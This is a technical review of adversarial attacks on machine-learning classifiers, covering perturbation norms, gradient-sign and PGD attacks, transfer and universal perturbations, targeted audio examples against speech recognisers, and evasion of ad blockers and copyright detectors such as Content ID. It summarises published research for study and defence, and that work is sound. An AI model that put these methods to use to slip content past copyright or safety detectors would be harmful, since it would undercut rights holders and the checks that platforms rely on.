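# Adversarial attacks on ad blockers, copyright detectors and speech recognisers

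## How an input is altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system deliberately changes the system's input so that the system makes a mistake but a person notices little or nothing. Most of the early research dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Researchers have since applied the same methods to ad blockers, which remove advertising from web pages; copyright detectors, which compare uploaded music and video with a library of protected works; and speech recognisers, which turn speech into text.

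Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, attacked a model of an ad blocker that searches screenshots for ads. One Facebook user's altered picture made it hide another user's ordinary post. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, altered two pop songs so that AudioTag, a music identifier, and YouTube's Content ID failed to recognise them, though listeners still could. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made recordings that sound almost like the originals, but DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribes them as any phrase the attacker chooses.

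### Measuring a small change

A computer stores a picture as a list of pixel brightness values and a recording as a list of sound sample values. If x is such a list, an adversarial example is a list x + δ that the classifier f misclassifies even though δ, the perturbation, is small.

Most papers measure the size of the change δ with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the attacker adds δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0.02). The ℓ2 norm is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.02. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel, with δ = (0.03, 0, 0), the ℓ2 norm is still 0.03 but the ℓ∞ norm rises to 0.03. The two norms can differ much more in large inputs.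 A change of 0.01 to each of a million values has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 10.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ norm of their changes at or below 4/255 when attacking ad classifiers that work on single frames of a page. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so no pixel changed by more than four levels. A norm only approximates how noticeable a change is. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can make both norms large, even though hardly anyone will see a difference.

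### Why so little is enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can change every input number by the same amount ε, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative, so that every change increases the sum. With n input numbers and weights of average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. For 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum rises by 10, although each input number changes by only 0.01.

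Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less, because it pushes up about as often as down and its effects mostly cancel out. In the example above, with weights of roughly equal size, it would typically move the sum by about 0.1.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their clearest demonstration uses a model that is linear in this sense, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel's value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% but left the digits readable.

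The gap between designed and random changes was smaller in tests on a working service. To get a song past AudioTag, random noise had to have about four times the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation designed by Saadatpanah and colleagues. They designed it on their own model, without access to AudioTag's, which probably removed much of its advantage over random noise.

### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network, the attacker cannot tell from inspection which way to change each input number, so an algorithm has to calculate it. The algorithm uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the classifier's output is from a specified answer. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each input number, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model, whereas an attack uses them to adjust the input and leaves the model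 unchanged.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed taking one step: add ε times the sign of the gradient to x, and stop. They called this the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of it as

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

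where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the input, α the step size, and Π the operation that brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original. A run goes like this:

1. Choose a limit ε on the perturbation and start from the original input, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every number by α in the direction that helps the attack.
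4. Clip: wherever a number now differs from its original by more than ε, set it back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Go back to the second step, until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants or the loss stops improving.

If a pixel has brightness 0.50, the limit on its change is 0.03 and each step is 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would make it 0.54, but clipping returns it to 0.53, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. With an ℓ2 limit, clipping scales down the whole perturbation δ until its ℓ2 norm is within the limit.

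The direction in step 3 depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants any wrong answer moves in the direction that increases the loss for the correct answer, while one who wants a particular answer moves in the direction that decreases the loss for that answer.

PGD could get stuck on a low peak, since the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures from two standard sets of small images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack which uses only gradients will do much better, which is why PGD became a common test for defences. Their evidence is experimental and does not rule out rare, much better perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss.

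Carlini and Wagner start with a high limit on how loud the perturbation can be. Each time the attack succeeds, they lower the limit and run the search again, ending with the quietest perturbation the method can find.

### Wrong in which direction

A detector can fail in two ways. In evasion, it misses something it should catch, so the ad appears or the protected song goes online. (Some surveys use "evasion" for any altered input to a trained model.) In a false trigger, it reacts to something it should ignore. The hidden Facebook post is a false trigger. So is a harmless patch of page background that a publisher designs to look like an ad to the blocker, to find out which visitors use one.

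Speech recognisers have more than two possible answers, so the attacker's aim matters more. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcription. Carlini and Wagner consider this mostly uninteresting, because an attacker gains little from a misspelling of "sentence". Their own attack is targeted, meaning the output must match a chosen phrase exactly. When the target is silence, the recogniser transcribes nothing while a person hears speech, which amounts to evasion.

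### What the attacker knows

PGD requires the gradient, which can only be computed with the model's inner values. An attack by someone who has these values is called white-box. *Sok* (2024), a review of attacks on voice-controlled systems, distinguishes white-box attacks from grey-box and black-box ones. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as its features or its training data. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs.

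How much an attacker knows about a classifier often depends on where the software runs. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so a publisher can download and study it. Content ID, YouTube's copyright detector, runs on YouTube's servers, and its workings are secret.

Some black-box attackers send the target many trial inputs instead of using gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, notes that this is usually much slower for each example but doesn't require the attacker to train a model first.

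In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and then gives the resulting examples to the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tried this on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent 800 queries, trained a logistic regression on the answers, and built adversarial examples against it. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of them wrong and Google's 88.94%.

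Transfer rates vary much more than those high figures suggest. In the same paper's tests on handwritten digits, a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the kind of model used to create them. For a deep neural network, the range was 0.82% to 38.27%. The competition report explains that attackers who cannot query the target can improve their chances by building examples that fool several substitute models at once.

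Attackers fared worse with speech, at least in 2020. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, found that examples made with gradients almost never transferred between speech recognisers, and failed even between two copies of a recogniser with the same architecture, training data, settings and initial random seed. Results for images or music fingerprints are therefore weak evidence about speech.

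A universal perturbation also saves effort, because one δ works on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) build one by going through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current δ fails to change an image's label, they compute the smallest extra change that would do it, add this to δ, and clip the sum to the limit. They built perturbations from 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others. A single δ changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network, without moving any pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

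The perturbations also transferred in part to other networks. One computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels assigned by each of five others. Such perturbations are the practical form of the attack for a publisher with thousands of changing pages, and Tramèr and colleagues used the method to make a single nearly transparent mask that covers a whole web page.

### How sound reaches a model

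A microphone turns air pressure into an electrical signal, and the computer records the signal's value, called a sample, at regular intervals. Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so five seconds of sound is a list of 80,000 numbers. This list is called the waveform, and an attacker can add a perturbation δ to it, as with a picture.

Many recognisers first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. In the usual method, as Abdullah and colleagues describe it, the software cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples at the rate above. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency in each frame, and the frames, side by side, form the spectrogram. Music fingerprinting commonly starts with a spectrogram too.

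The next steps imitate the ear. People tell low frequencies apart better than high ones, and the Mel scale stretches and squeezes frequency accordingly:

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

with f in hertz. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz covers about 521 units on this scale, and the equally wide step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138. The software adds up the strengths in bands along the scale and takes their logarithm, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. By Abdullah and colleagues' account a sound needs eight times the intensity to seem twice as loud. Finally a cosine transform condenses each frame into a short list of numbers, the Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, and drops the components that carry little information. From these the model estimates which character someone is speaking in each frame, and a decoder joins the characters into words. Some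 systems stop at the spectrum or learn their own features.

This processing only roughly approximates human hearing, so two sounds that differ greatly to a person can end up with similar coefficients. Abdullah and colleagues point out that attacks on this fixed stage depend less on the particular model than gradient attacks do. Microphones are another weak point because they can respond to frequencies above about 20,000 Hz, which people cannot hear. DolphinAttack exploits this with ultrasonic voice commands. The processing also does not protect a recogniser from PGD-like methods, since Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through every stage of it, back to the individual audio samples.

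Papers on sound usually give the size of δ in decibels, a logarithmic way to state a ratio. Carlini and Wagner compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the original:

dB = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

"Audio Adversarial Examples" measures the peak of the perturbation δ relative to the peak of the original recording, in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the original's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. The first version of the paper's attack averaged −31 dB, or about one thirty-fifth, which the paper compares to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. For 95% of the examples, the figure was between −15 and −45 dB. Like the norms, this measure does not account for how people hear, since the same δ is easier to hear in a pause than under loud speech.

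### The parts of a threat model

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker could do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a standard vocabulary for threat models. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For altered inputs to finished systems, it also helps to ask whether the input arrives as a file or through a sensor, and what the attack must leave undisturbed. The answers differ considerably across the opening cases.

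| | Ad blocker (Tramèr and colleagues) | Copyright detector (Saadatpanah and colleagues) | Speech recogniser (Carlini and Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | False trigger: hide another user's post | Evasion | A chosen transcription |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box, with a substitute model | White-box |
| Control | One picture on a page full of other people's content | The whole audio file | The whole audio file |
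| Delivery | File, which the browser draws into the page | File | File |
| Must not disturb | The look of the page | The listener's recognition of the song | The sound of the original recording |

None of the three attacks passes through a camera or a microphone. This is realistic for copyright detectors, since people upload files. For voice assistants it is a serious restriction, because the attacker usually has to play the sound through a loudspeaker, and the room and the microphone alter δ. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, considers file-only attacks on speech of limited practical value, and adds that attacks that work over the air are typically audible to people. The ad blocker is an intermediate case, because the picture reaches the browser intact but the attacker cannot foresee what will appear next to it in the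 screenshot. The perturbation therefore has to work with many different neighbours.

The last row of the table depends on the attacker's interests. A publisher wants its readers to stay and has to obey the rules on labelling ads, so it cannot deface the page to beat the blocker. Gilmer and colleagues have argued that real attackers often face no such limit, while Tramèr and colleagues hold that attackers do face one in ad blocking.

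## Ad blockers that read a page's code

Most ad blockers examine a page's code. The code lists the page's elements, such as headings, pictures and frames, and contains scripts, small programs that can add elements or fetch more material. The browser requests each picture, frame or script file from an address on a server, and ads mostly come from an advertising company's server. A blocker that reads the code can cancel the request for an ad before the ad arrives. Companies use the same kind of request to track people from site to site, so most research on these blockers treats ads and trackers as one class.

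### Filter lists and how sites get round them

Ad blockers of this kind usually use a filter list, a set of rules maintained by hand. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, distinguish two kinds of rule. Some cancel requests to known advertising addresses, for example every request to ads.example.com. Others hide elements that remain on the page, for example every element named "top-banner". Volunteers maintain the standard list, EasyList, in public, and anyone may copy and change it.

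Both kinds of rule match particular text that the site or its advertising partner controls. The first rule stops matching if the ad company moves to a new domain, and the second fails if the site gives its elements random names. The volunteers then have to write new rules, which can take as long as three months, according to earlier work cited in *WEBGRAPH* (Siby, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021). *AdVersa* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,148 new rules in one month's versions of the five lists it used.

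Facebook went further and scrambled its markup, the code that tells the browser what to display. Facebook has to label ads as "Sponsored", so blockers searched the code for that word. It then split the word into single letters, put them in separate elements, and added extra letters that its style rules hid. A blocker reading the code found something like "SpSonSsoSredS", while users still saw "Sponsored". This is one reason researchers turned to blockers that look at the rendered page.

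CNAME cloaking hides the ad company's domain. The Domain Name System translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers, and a CNAME record makes one name an alias for another. Suppose news.example makes stats.news.example an alias for tracker.example. The page's requests to stats.news.example then go to the tracker's server, but a rule against tracker.example does not match because the address looks like part of the site. The site only has to add one record. Siby and colleagues cite a measurement from October 2020 that found such trackers on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites. Another, from January 2020, found them on 1,762 of the top 300,000, or about 0.6%, so large sites seem to use the method much more than small ones.

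### AdGraph

Filter rules block or allow each request based only on its address. In *ADGRAPH*, Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues (2018) wanted to also take into account how the request came about. They modified Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, to build a graph while a page loads. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The nodes represent page elements, scripts, network requests and the parser, the part of the browser that reads the page's original code. The edges record which element contains which, which script created or changed an element, and which element or script sent a request.

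Suppose a script inserts a frame into a news article and the frame requests an image from ads.example.com. The graph links the script to the frame and the frame to the request. If the ad company moves the image to another domain, these links stay the same.

AdGraph uses the graph to compute features for each request. Iqbal and colleagues count 64 features, while later work counts 65. Content features describe the request itself, such as the length of its address, whether the address contains words like "banner", and whether it leads to a third party (a domain other than the site's own). Structural features describe the request's place in the graph, such as how many connections its neighbours have or whether a script has modified the element that sent it, as well as the size of the whole graph. In Iqbal and colleagues' data, more than 90% of ads came from third parties, and ads had longer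 addresses on average.

A random forest of 100 decision trees determines whether the browser sends or cancels a request. Each tree is a series of tests, such as whether the address exceeds a certain length and then whether a script created the parent element. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest's output is the majority vote of the trees.

Iqbal and colleagues trained and tested AdGraph's random forest on 540,341 requests from 8,998 popular sites, labelled using eight filter lists. It agreed with the lists on 95.33% of requests, but the lists themselves make mistakes. The researchers checked 282 images that AdGraph blocked and the lists let through, and found that 132 were ads or trackers.

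Iqbal and colleagues argue that the graph should also make AdGraph harder to evade. An ad company can rewrite a request's address without changing anything else, but to alter the request's place in the graph it has to change the neighbouring elements too.

### A4, an attack that has to produce a working page

*A4* (2020), a paper by Zhu and colleagues, tested that argument. The attacker is the website, which alters its own pages so that its partner's ads get past AdGraph.

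Any list of pixel values in the allowed range is a picture, but a list of AdGraph features may not correspond to any possible page. For example, the number of elements must be a whole number, and an address either contains a semicolon or does not. Even a valid page is useless to the attacker if it no longer loads the ad. Distance norms, which suit pictures, are therefore a poor guide to which changes to a page are acceptable.

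The random forest also makes the attack harder because it has no useful gradient. A slight change in the address length usually changes no tree's output unless the length crosses a threshold. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a transfer attack. Their grey-box attacker knows AdGraph's features and training data and can obtain its classification of a request. The researchers trained a neural network on the forest's classifications, reached 91% agreement, and computed gradients on the network instead.

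Zhu and colleagues let the attack change seven features. Six concern the address: its length, and whether it contains ad keywords, ad dimensions, special characters, a semicolon or the site's own domain. The seventh is the total number of nodes in the graph. To keep the ad working, the attack may add elements but not remove any. It writes keywords in a different character encoding, which the ad server can decode but AdGraph's keyword search did not detect. It lengthens the address by adding random characters to a part that the server ignores. The ad company might have to adjust its servers to handle such addresses, and Zhu and colleagues assume it would do so to recover lost revenue.

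Adding elements has side effects. If the attack calls for 40 more nodes and hangs them all on one element, that element becomes unusually crowded, which shifts a feature describing how well connected the nodes are. Spreading the 40 nodes over many elements shifts it much less. Because the attacker can't calculate all such shifts in advance, A4 runs in a loop:

1. Take several gradient steps on the substitute network, as in PGD.
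2. Move every feature to the nearest permitted value, for example a whole number of nodes.
3. Build the altered page, trying both ways of placing the extra nodes, and measure all its features again.
4. Submit the measured features to the random forest. If it still detects an ad, search again with a larger step.

The researchers tested A4 on 1,430 ad requests from the 500 most popular sites, and 857 (59.93%) got through. More than 90% of the successes took five rounds or fewer. Ordinary PGD, without the rules, produced no usable pages. With the rules but only one round, the success rate was 32.52%. The abstract's claim that A4 beats the state of the art by 84.3% is based on the relative increase from 32.52% to 59.93%. That compares A4 with a cut-down version of itself, not with another team's attack.

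Changing only the address features gave a success rate of 37.10%, so a good part of the full attack's success came from changing the number of nodes on the page. That number is the same for an ad and the article next to it. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise designers to drop such page-wide features, which help the classifier little and make attacks easier.

The altered pages looked the same to users, but successful attacks lengthened the address by about 21,000 characters on average. Many web servers reject addresses that long unless someone reconfigures the server, and a blocker could easily check for such addresses. The team's later conference paper, *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples* (2021), reports a success rate of about 81% for A4 against AdGraph and a relative gain of 145.5%, which again implies a baseline of about 33%.

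### WebGraph and the behaviour of trackers

A tracker can also get past AdGraph without using gradients. Siby and colleagues rebuilt AdGraph, reaching 92.33% accuracy, and tested it on pages from 10,000 sites. Their attacker is the tracking company, which can rename its own domains and change the parameters at the end of its addresses. The researchers made these changes at random. The rebuilt AdGraph reclassified 60,270 of the 691,602 altered addresses from tracker to harmless, a rate of 8.72%.

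The rate rose to 96.62% under the assumption that the site lends the tracker a subdomain, as in CNAME cloaking. The three features that mattered most to the classifier were the length of the address, whether its domain is a subdomain of the site, and whether it belongs to a third party. A borrowed subdomain changes the last two, which explains the jump.

WebGraph, Siby and colleagues' own system, drops the content features and instead follows what trackers do with information. A tracker recognises a person by an identifier, usually kept in a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores for each domain. Browsers do not normally let one company read another's cookies, but two trackers can still combine their records. A script from the first tracker reads that tracker's cookie and writes the identifier into the address of a request to the second. The browser automatically attaches the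 second tracker's cookie to that request, so the second company now holds both identifiers and knows that they belong to the same person.

WebGraph adds nodes for stored values such as cookies, and edges wherever a stored value appears in a request. In the researchers' data, ad and tracking requests carried a cookie value in their address 589,218 times, compared with 89,564 times for other requests. Renaming a domain does not remove this pattern, so a tracker that wants to hide it has to change how it stores and shares identifiers, often in coordination with the companies that receive them.

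WebGraph let through 8.34% of the altered addresses in the attack with borrowed subdomains. Some got through because random changes to an address can also destroy the copy of the identifier in it. Removing content features made WebGraph more robust but lowered its accuracy from 94.32% to 86.93%.

The 8.34%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 8%, comes from an attack on features that WebGraph does not use. Siby and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on its graph. The attacker could query WebGraph without limit and could add elements, send a chain of redirects through scripts, or disguise identifiers in an encoding that WebGraph does not follow. At each step, the search kept the change that best balanced getting the attacker's own requests through against having harmless ones flagged. On 100 pages of at most 250 nodes each, an average of 38.6% of the attacker's requests got through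 when the graph could grow by 5%, and 52.48% when it could grow by 20%.

However, each element that the attack adds also changes the features of other nodes, so on average 3.88% of the harmless requests were wrongly flagged. The attack succeeded completely without wrongly flagging any requests on only 13 pages, and on nine pages the rate of wrong flags was higher than the success rate. The researchers then blocked the wrongly flagged requests on the 21 affected pages that they could still check. Three pages lost their main function and two lost a minor one, and a tracker gains nothing if visitors leave a broken page. The search was also slow, taking a median of 29 minutes per page, and its result may be useless once the page changes.

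Redirecting and disguising worked better than adding elements and did less damage. They target the behaviour that WebGraph relies on, but to use them a tracker has to reorganise how it exchanges identifiers. Siby and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to their implementation, which follows only common storage methods and encodings. Following all information through the browser would close more gaps but could make the browser a hundred or more times slower.

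### AdFlush and one perturbation for many pages

Kiho Lee and colleagues designed AdFlush (2024) for everyday use. They examined 883 features from earlier research and kept 27, few enough for a browser extension. They tested its robustness against random address changes and obfuscated scripts, but not against perturbations designed to mislead it.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran that test on AdFlush and three other blockers in *You Only Perturb Once*. Their attack, YOPO, computes a universal perturbation, a single set of feature changes for ad requests on many sites. They found that A4 needed almost 14 minutes per request, and a page in their data contained 8.6 ad or tracking requests on average. YOPO needed about 32 seconds to compute its perturbation, and only had to do so once.

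The attacker in YOPO is an ad company working with a publisher. It sees only whether the blocker allows or blocks a request, and trains a substitute model on these decisions. The attack then uses PGD with a penalty on each feature to favour changes that are easy to make and hard to notice. It makes these changes by adding elements around the request, altering the address, or appending script. YOPO excludes CNAME cloaking. The success rates were 92.27% against AdGraph, 85.81% against PageGraph (an extension of AdGraph), 71.50% against WebGraph and 61.91% against AdFlush. Of 400 altered pages, 14 lost some function.

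Shin and colleagues trace the weakness mainly to yes-or-no features and categories that are unevenly distributed in the training data. Processing that data differently lowered the four rates to between 40.41% and 64.51%.

### AdVersa

The abstract of *AdVersa*, by Lim and colleagues, opens with evasion rates of 57–92% for existing systems. Some of the team had worked on AdFlush. They take the range from YOPO, by Shin and colleagues, although the lowest of the four rates in the YOPO abstract is 61.91%. When Lim and colleagues repeated the attack, they got much lower rates. They attribute the difference to errors in the YOPO copies of the blockers. Shin and colleagues had rebuilt AdFlush with a different type of classifier and given WebGraph the content features that its designers had deliberately removed.

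| Blocker | Random address changes (Siby and colleagues) | YOPO (Shin and colleagues) | YOPO, repeated, highest rate (Lim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 8.72%; 96.62% with a borrowed subdomain | 92.27% | 64.81% |
| WebGraph | 8.34% with a borrowed subdomain | 71.50% | 44.44% |
| AdFlush | not tested | 61.91% | 32.21% |
| AdVersa | not tested | not tested | 23.64% |

AdVersa relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. It computes them for the requested address, the site's domain and the script code. Of its 205 features, 187 come from the addresses and domains, eight come from the code, and ten are hand-made ones like AdGraph's. It is easy to see how to change the length of an address, but hard to tell which change to a script would raise the 26th number of its embedding without affecting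 the others.

AdVersa had an F1 score of 98.23% on sites similar to its training data and 91.47% on domains not in that data. The F1 score combines the share of ads caught with the share of blocked requests that were ads.

The evidence that AdVersa is robust is weaker than the table suggests. In the main test, Lim and colleagues did not let the attack change the code embeddings or the address embeddings, which they tested separately. Their assumption that an attacker can't change the code embeddings favours the defender, although they call it conservative. They support it with one example, in which they perturbed a tracking script's embedding with PGD and translated the result back into code. The code no longer ran, and once they had repaired it, AdVersa detected it again. When they also let the attack change the address embeddings, the highest success rate rose only slightly, to 24.66%,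 but they did not show that real addresses could produce the altered embeddings.

An adaptive attacker could start with a working script, rewrite it in ways that preserve its function, and query AdVersa after each change, without having to translate an embedding back into code. Siby and colleagues searched in a similar way over changes that kept a page working. Lim and colleagues' own threat model allows such an attack on AdVersa, because it gives the attacker a copy of the blocker and unlimited queries. YOPO, by contrast, predates AdVersa and targets features that an attacker can set directly.

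The attack on AdVersa evidently missed perturbations that work. When every feature counted equally toward the budget, its success rate fell from 9.41% at a budget of 5 to 1.14% at a budget of 10, even though an attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can. The 23.64% rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. At the largest budget, the worst rate for AdFlush was 32.21%, about 1.4 times AdVersa's, which is less than the twofold difference in robustness that the abstract claims.

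### What people actually use

Widely used blockers still rely mainly on filter lists. Lim and colleagues' examples include the extensions Adblock Plus, uBlock Origin and Ghostery, and the built-in protection in Firefox and Brave. Privacy Badger is a partial exception. According to Iqbal and colleagues, it identifies an outside domain as a tracker when that domain tracks the user on three or more sites. A publisher can often evade a filter list with a new domain, a random element name or a borrowed subdomain until someone writes a new rule, and needs no substitute model or gradient to do so.

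Browser makers influence which methods are practical. Chrome's older interface let an extension inspect each request and decide whether to block it. Its replacement, Manifest V3, requires the extension to submit its rules in advance and limits their number, as Gamba and colleagues describe. Firefox kept the older interface, and Brave applies the community lists itself. A classifier that evaluates every request is hard to implement as a fixed set of rules. AdVersa works around this by sending the browser's traffic through a separate program on the user's computer.

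Siby and colleagues intend WebGraph to scan sites offline and help maintainers update filter lists, rather than run in the browser. Publishers could then no longer query the classifier in their readers' browsers, but a tracker that evaded it during a scan could stay off the lists and go unblocked for everyone who uses them.

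## Ad blockers that look at the rendered page

A publisher can rename addresses and scramble markup without readers noticing, but it has less freedom to change how an ad looks. The US Federal Trade Commission requires that people can recognise paid advertising as advertising, and two European Union directives contain similar rules. In *The Future of Ad Blocking* (2017), Storey, Reisman and colleagues proposed perceptual ad blocking, which ignores the code and recognises ads the way people do. They argued that a publisher can escape such a blocker only by disguising ads from people as well, which is illegal.

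Many ads also carry a standard label, a small icon that companies in the AdChoices industry programme put on their ads, usually in the top right corner. An ad company can get past a filter rule by changing an ad's address, but to get past a blocker that searches for the icon, it would need the industry to approve a different label.

Storey and colleagues' prototype, Ad-Highlighter, was a Chrome extension that searched for such labels. On Facebook, it picked out boxes about as wide as a post, then looked for the word "Sponsored" and a link to Facebook's page about advertising. On other sites, it compared images with stored copies of the AdChoices logo, and it could also use optical character recognition (OCR) to read text in images. The extension had about 30,000 users within weeks of its release in April 2017, although it only highlighted ads. The researchers left out blocking to avoid legal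 and ethical disputes.

Ad-Highlighter found all 50 ads in a test on Facebook. On 100 news sites, it flagged 208 of the 212 frames that held an AdChoices ad and wrongly flagged three of the 241 other frames. The bigger gap was that many ads lacked the AdChoices label. Of 173 news-site ads the researchers examined, 107 had it and 37 had no label at all. Perceptual blocking also does nothing to stop tracking, because the browser has to fetch an ad before the blocker can analyse it.

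### Elements, frames and whole pages

Tramèr and colleagues sort perceptual ad blockers by what the classifier receives: single page elements, rendered frames, or a screenshot of the whole page.

Ad-Highlighter examines individual elements from the page's code, where an image can differ from what appears on the screen. The news site cnn.com, for example, kept several logos in one image file and used style rules to show one at a time. Ad-Highlighter compared the whole file with its stored logos and found no match. Sites combine images this way to reduce the number of requests, but a publisher could also do it to evade a blocker, or could cut the logo into pieces. Ad-Highlighter also failed to recognise Facebook's scrambled "Sponsored" label.

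A blocker avoids these tricks if it works on the pixels the browser draws. In *PERCIVAL*, Din, Tigas and colleagues (2019) built such a blocker into Chromium and Brave. A browser has to decode every image into pixels before showing it. Percival passes these pixels to a 1.76-megabyte neural network, which takes about 11 milliseconds to decide whether the image is an ad. If it is, Percival erases it. In Chromium, Percival delayed the typical page by 178 milliseconds. Tramèr and colleagues count Percival as a frame-based design.

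On 6,930 images from news sites, Percival's classifications matched labels derived from EasyList 96.76% of the time. It did worse on Facebook, where it hid 248 of 354 ads and 68 of 1,830 items that were not ads over 35 days of ordinary browsing on two accounts. It caught the ads in the side column but missed many in the news feed, where ads look like posts, and it hid some ordinary posts by company pages.

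Sentinel, a neural network for Adblock Plus, looked for ads in screenshots of whole pages and did not need the page's code. Woolford (2018) announced it in *Sentinel is Online*, saying that it would learn from screenshots of Facebook feeds, which users could send to a chat bot. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it was based on the object detector YOLOv3. For each screenshot, YOLOv3 proposes 10,647 rectangles that may contain an ad, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and keeps those above 0.5.

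### Seven classifiers and their errors

Tramèr and colleagues tested seven classifiers that cover all three designs. The test data were small images, frames, and 20 screenshots showing 30 ads, all from ten popular news sites. Sentinel's network was not public, so the researchers trained their own page detector with the same architecture on 2,901 screenshots of news pages. They also trained a detector to find the AdChoices logo in a frame. The team members who built these two models did not communicate with those who attacked them, so that nobody could build a model to suit the attack.

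The table shows each classifier's errors on unaltered data, the change the attacker could make, and how often the altered ad or label escaped detection.

| Classifier | Missed | False alarms | Permitted change | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements: average hashing | 3 of 41 logos | 3 of 824 | up to 3 blank rows or columns | 100% |
| Elements: SIFT | 0 of 17 logos | 2 of 824 | ℓ2 ≤ 1.5 | 100% |
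| Elements: OCR | 1 of 17 logos | 0 of 824 | ℓ2 ≤ 2.0 | 100% |
| Frames: YOLOv3, searching for the logo | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 | 100% |
| Frames: ResNet, recognising ads | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | ℓ∞ ≤ 2/255 | 100% |
| Frames: Percival | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | ℓ∞ ≤ 2/255 | 100% |
| Whole page: YOLOv3, searching for ads | 6 of 30 | 2 in all | 99% transparent mask over any page | 100% |
| The same detector, BBC pages | | | strip below the ad, ℓ∞ ≤ 3/255 | 100% |
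| The same detector, BBC pages | | | the ad itself, ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 | 95% |

The classifiers' error rates are not comparable because each took a different kind of input. Some classifiers performed poorly even without an attack. ResNet, a network other researchers had trained to distinguish ads from other images, missed more than half of the ads. Exact matching against a list of logo images, which the team included for comparison, missed 33 of 41 logos because so many variants are in use.

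For the attack on the BBC's ad frames, the paper's table gives a success rate of 95% and its text gives 100%. The test set for that site had 20 screenshots, so the two figures differ by one page. A perfect score on so few pages doesn't show that the attack always works, since an attack that works on 90% of pages would succeed on all 20 about one time in eight.

### Altering logos and ads

Average hashing shrinks an image to a fixed size and assigns a 1 to each pixel brighter than the image's average and a 0 to every other pixel. Two images match if their hashes differ in only a few bits. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the hash is 1010. Making the pixels slightly brighter or darker leaves the hash unchanged, so a perturbation with a small norm doesn't affect the match. But if the attacker inserts a blank pixel of brightness 0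 at the front and the last pixel drops out, the image becomes 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and every bit of the hash flips, giving 0101. Tramèr and colleagues added up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, which don't change how it looks on top of an ad.

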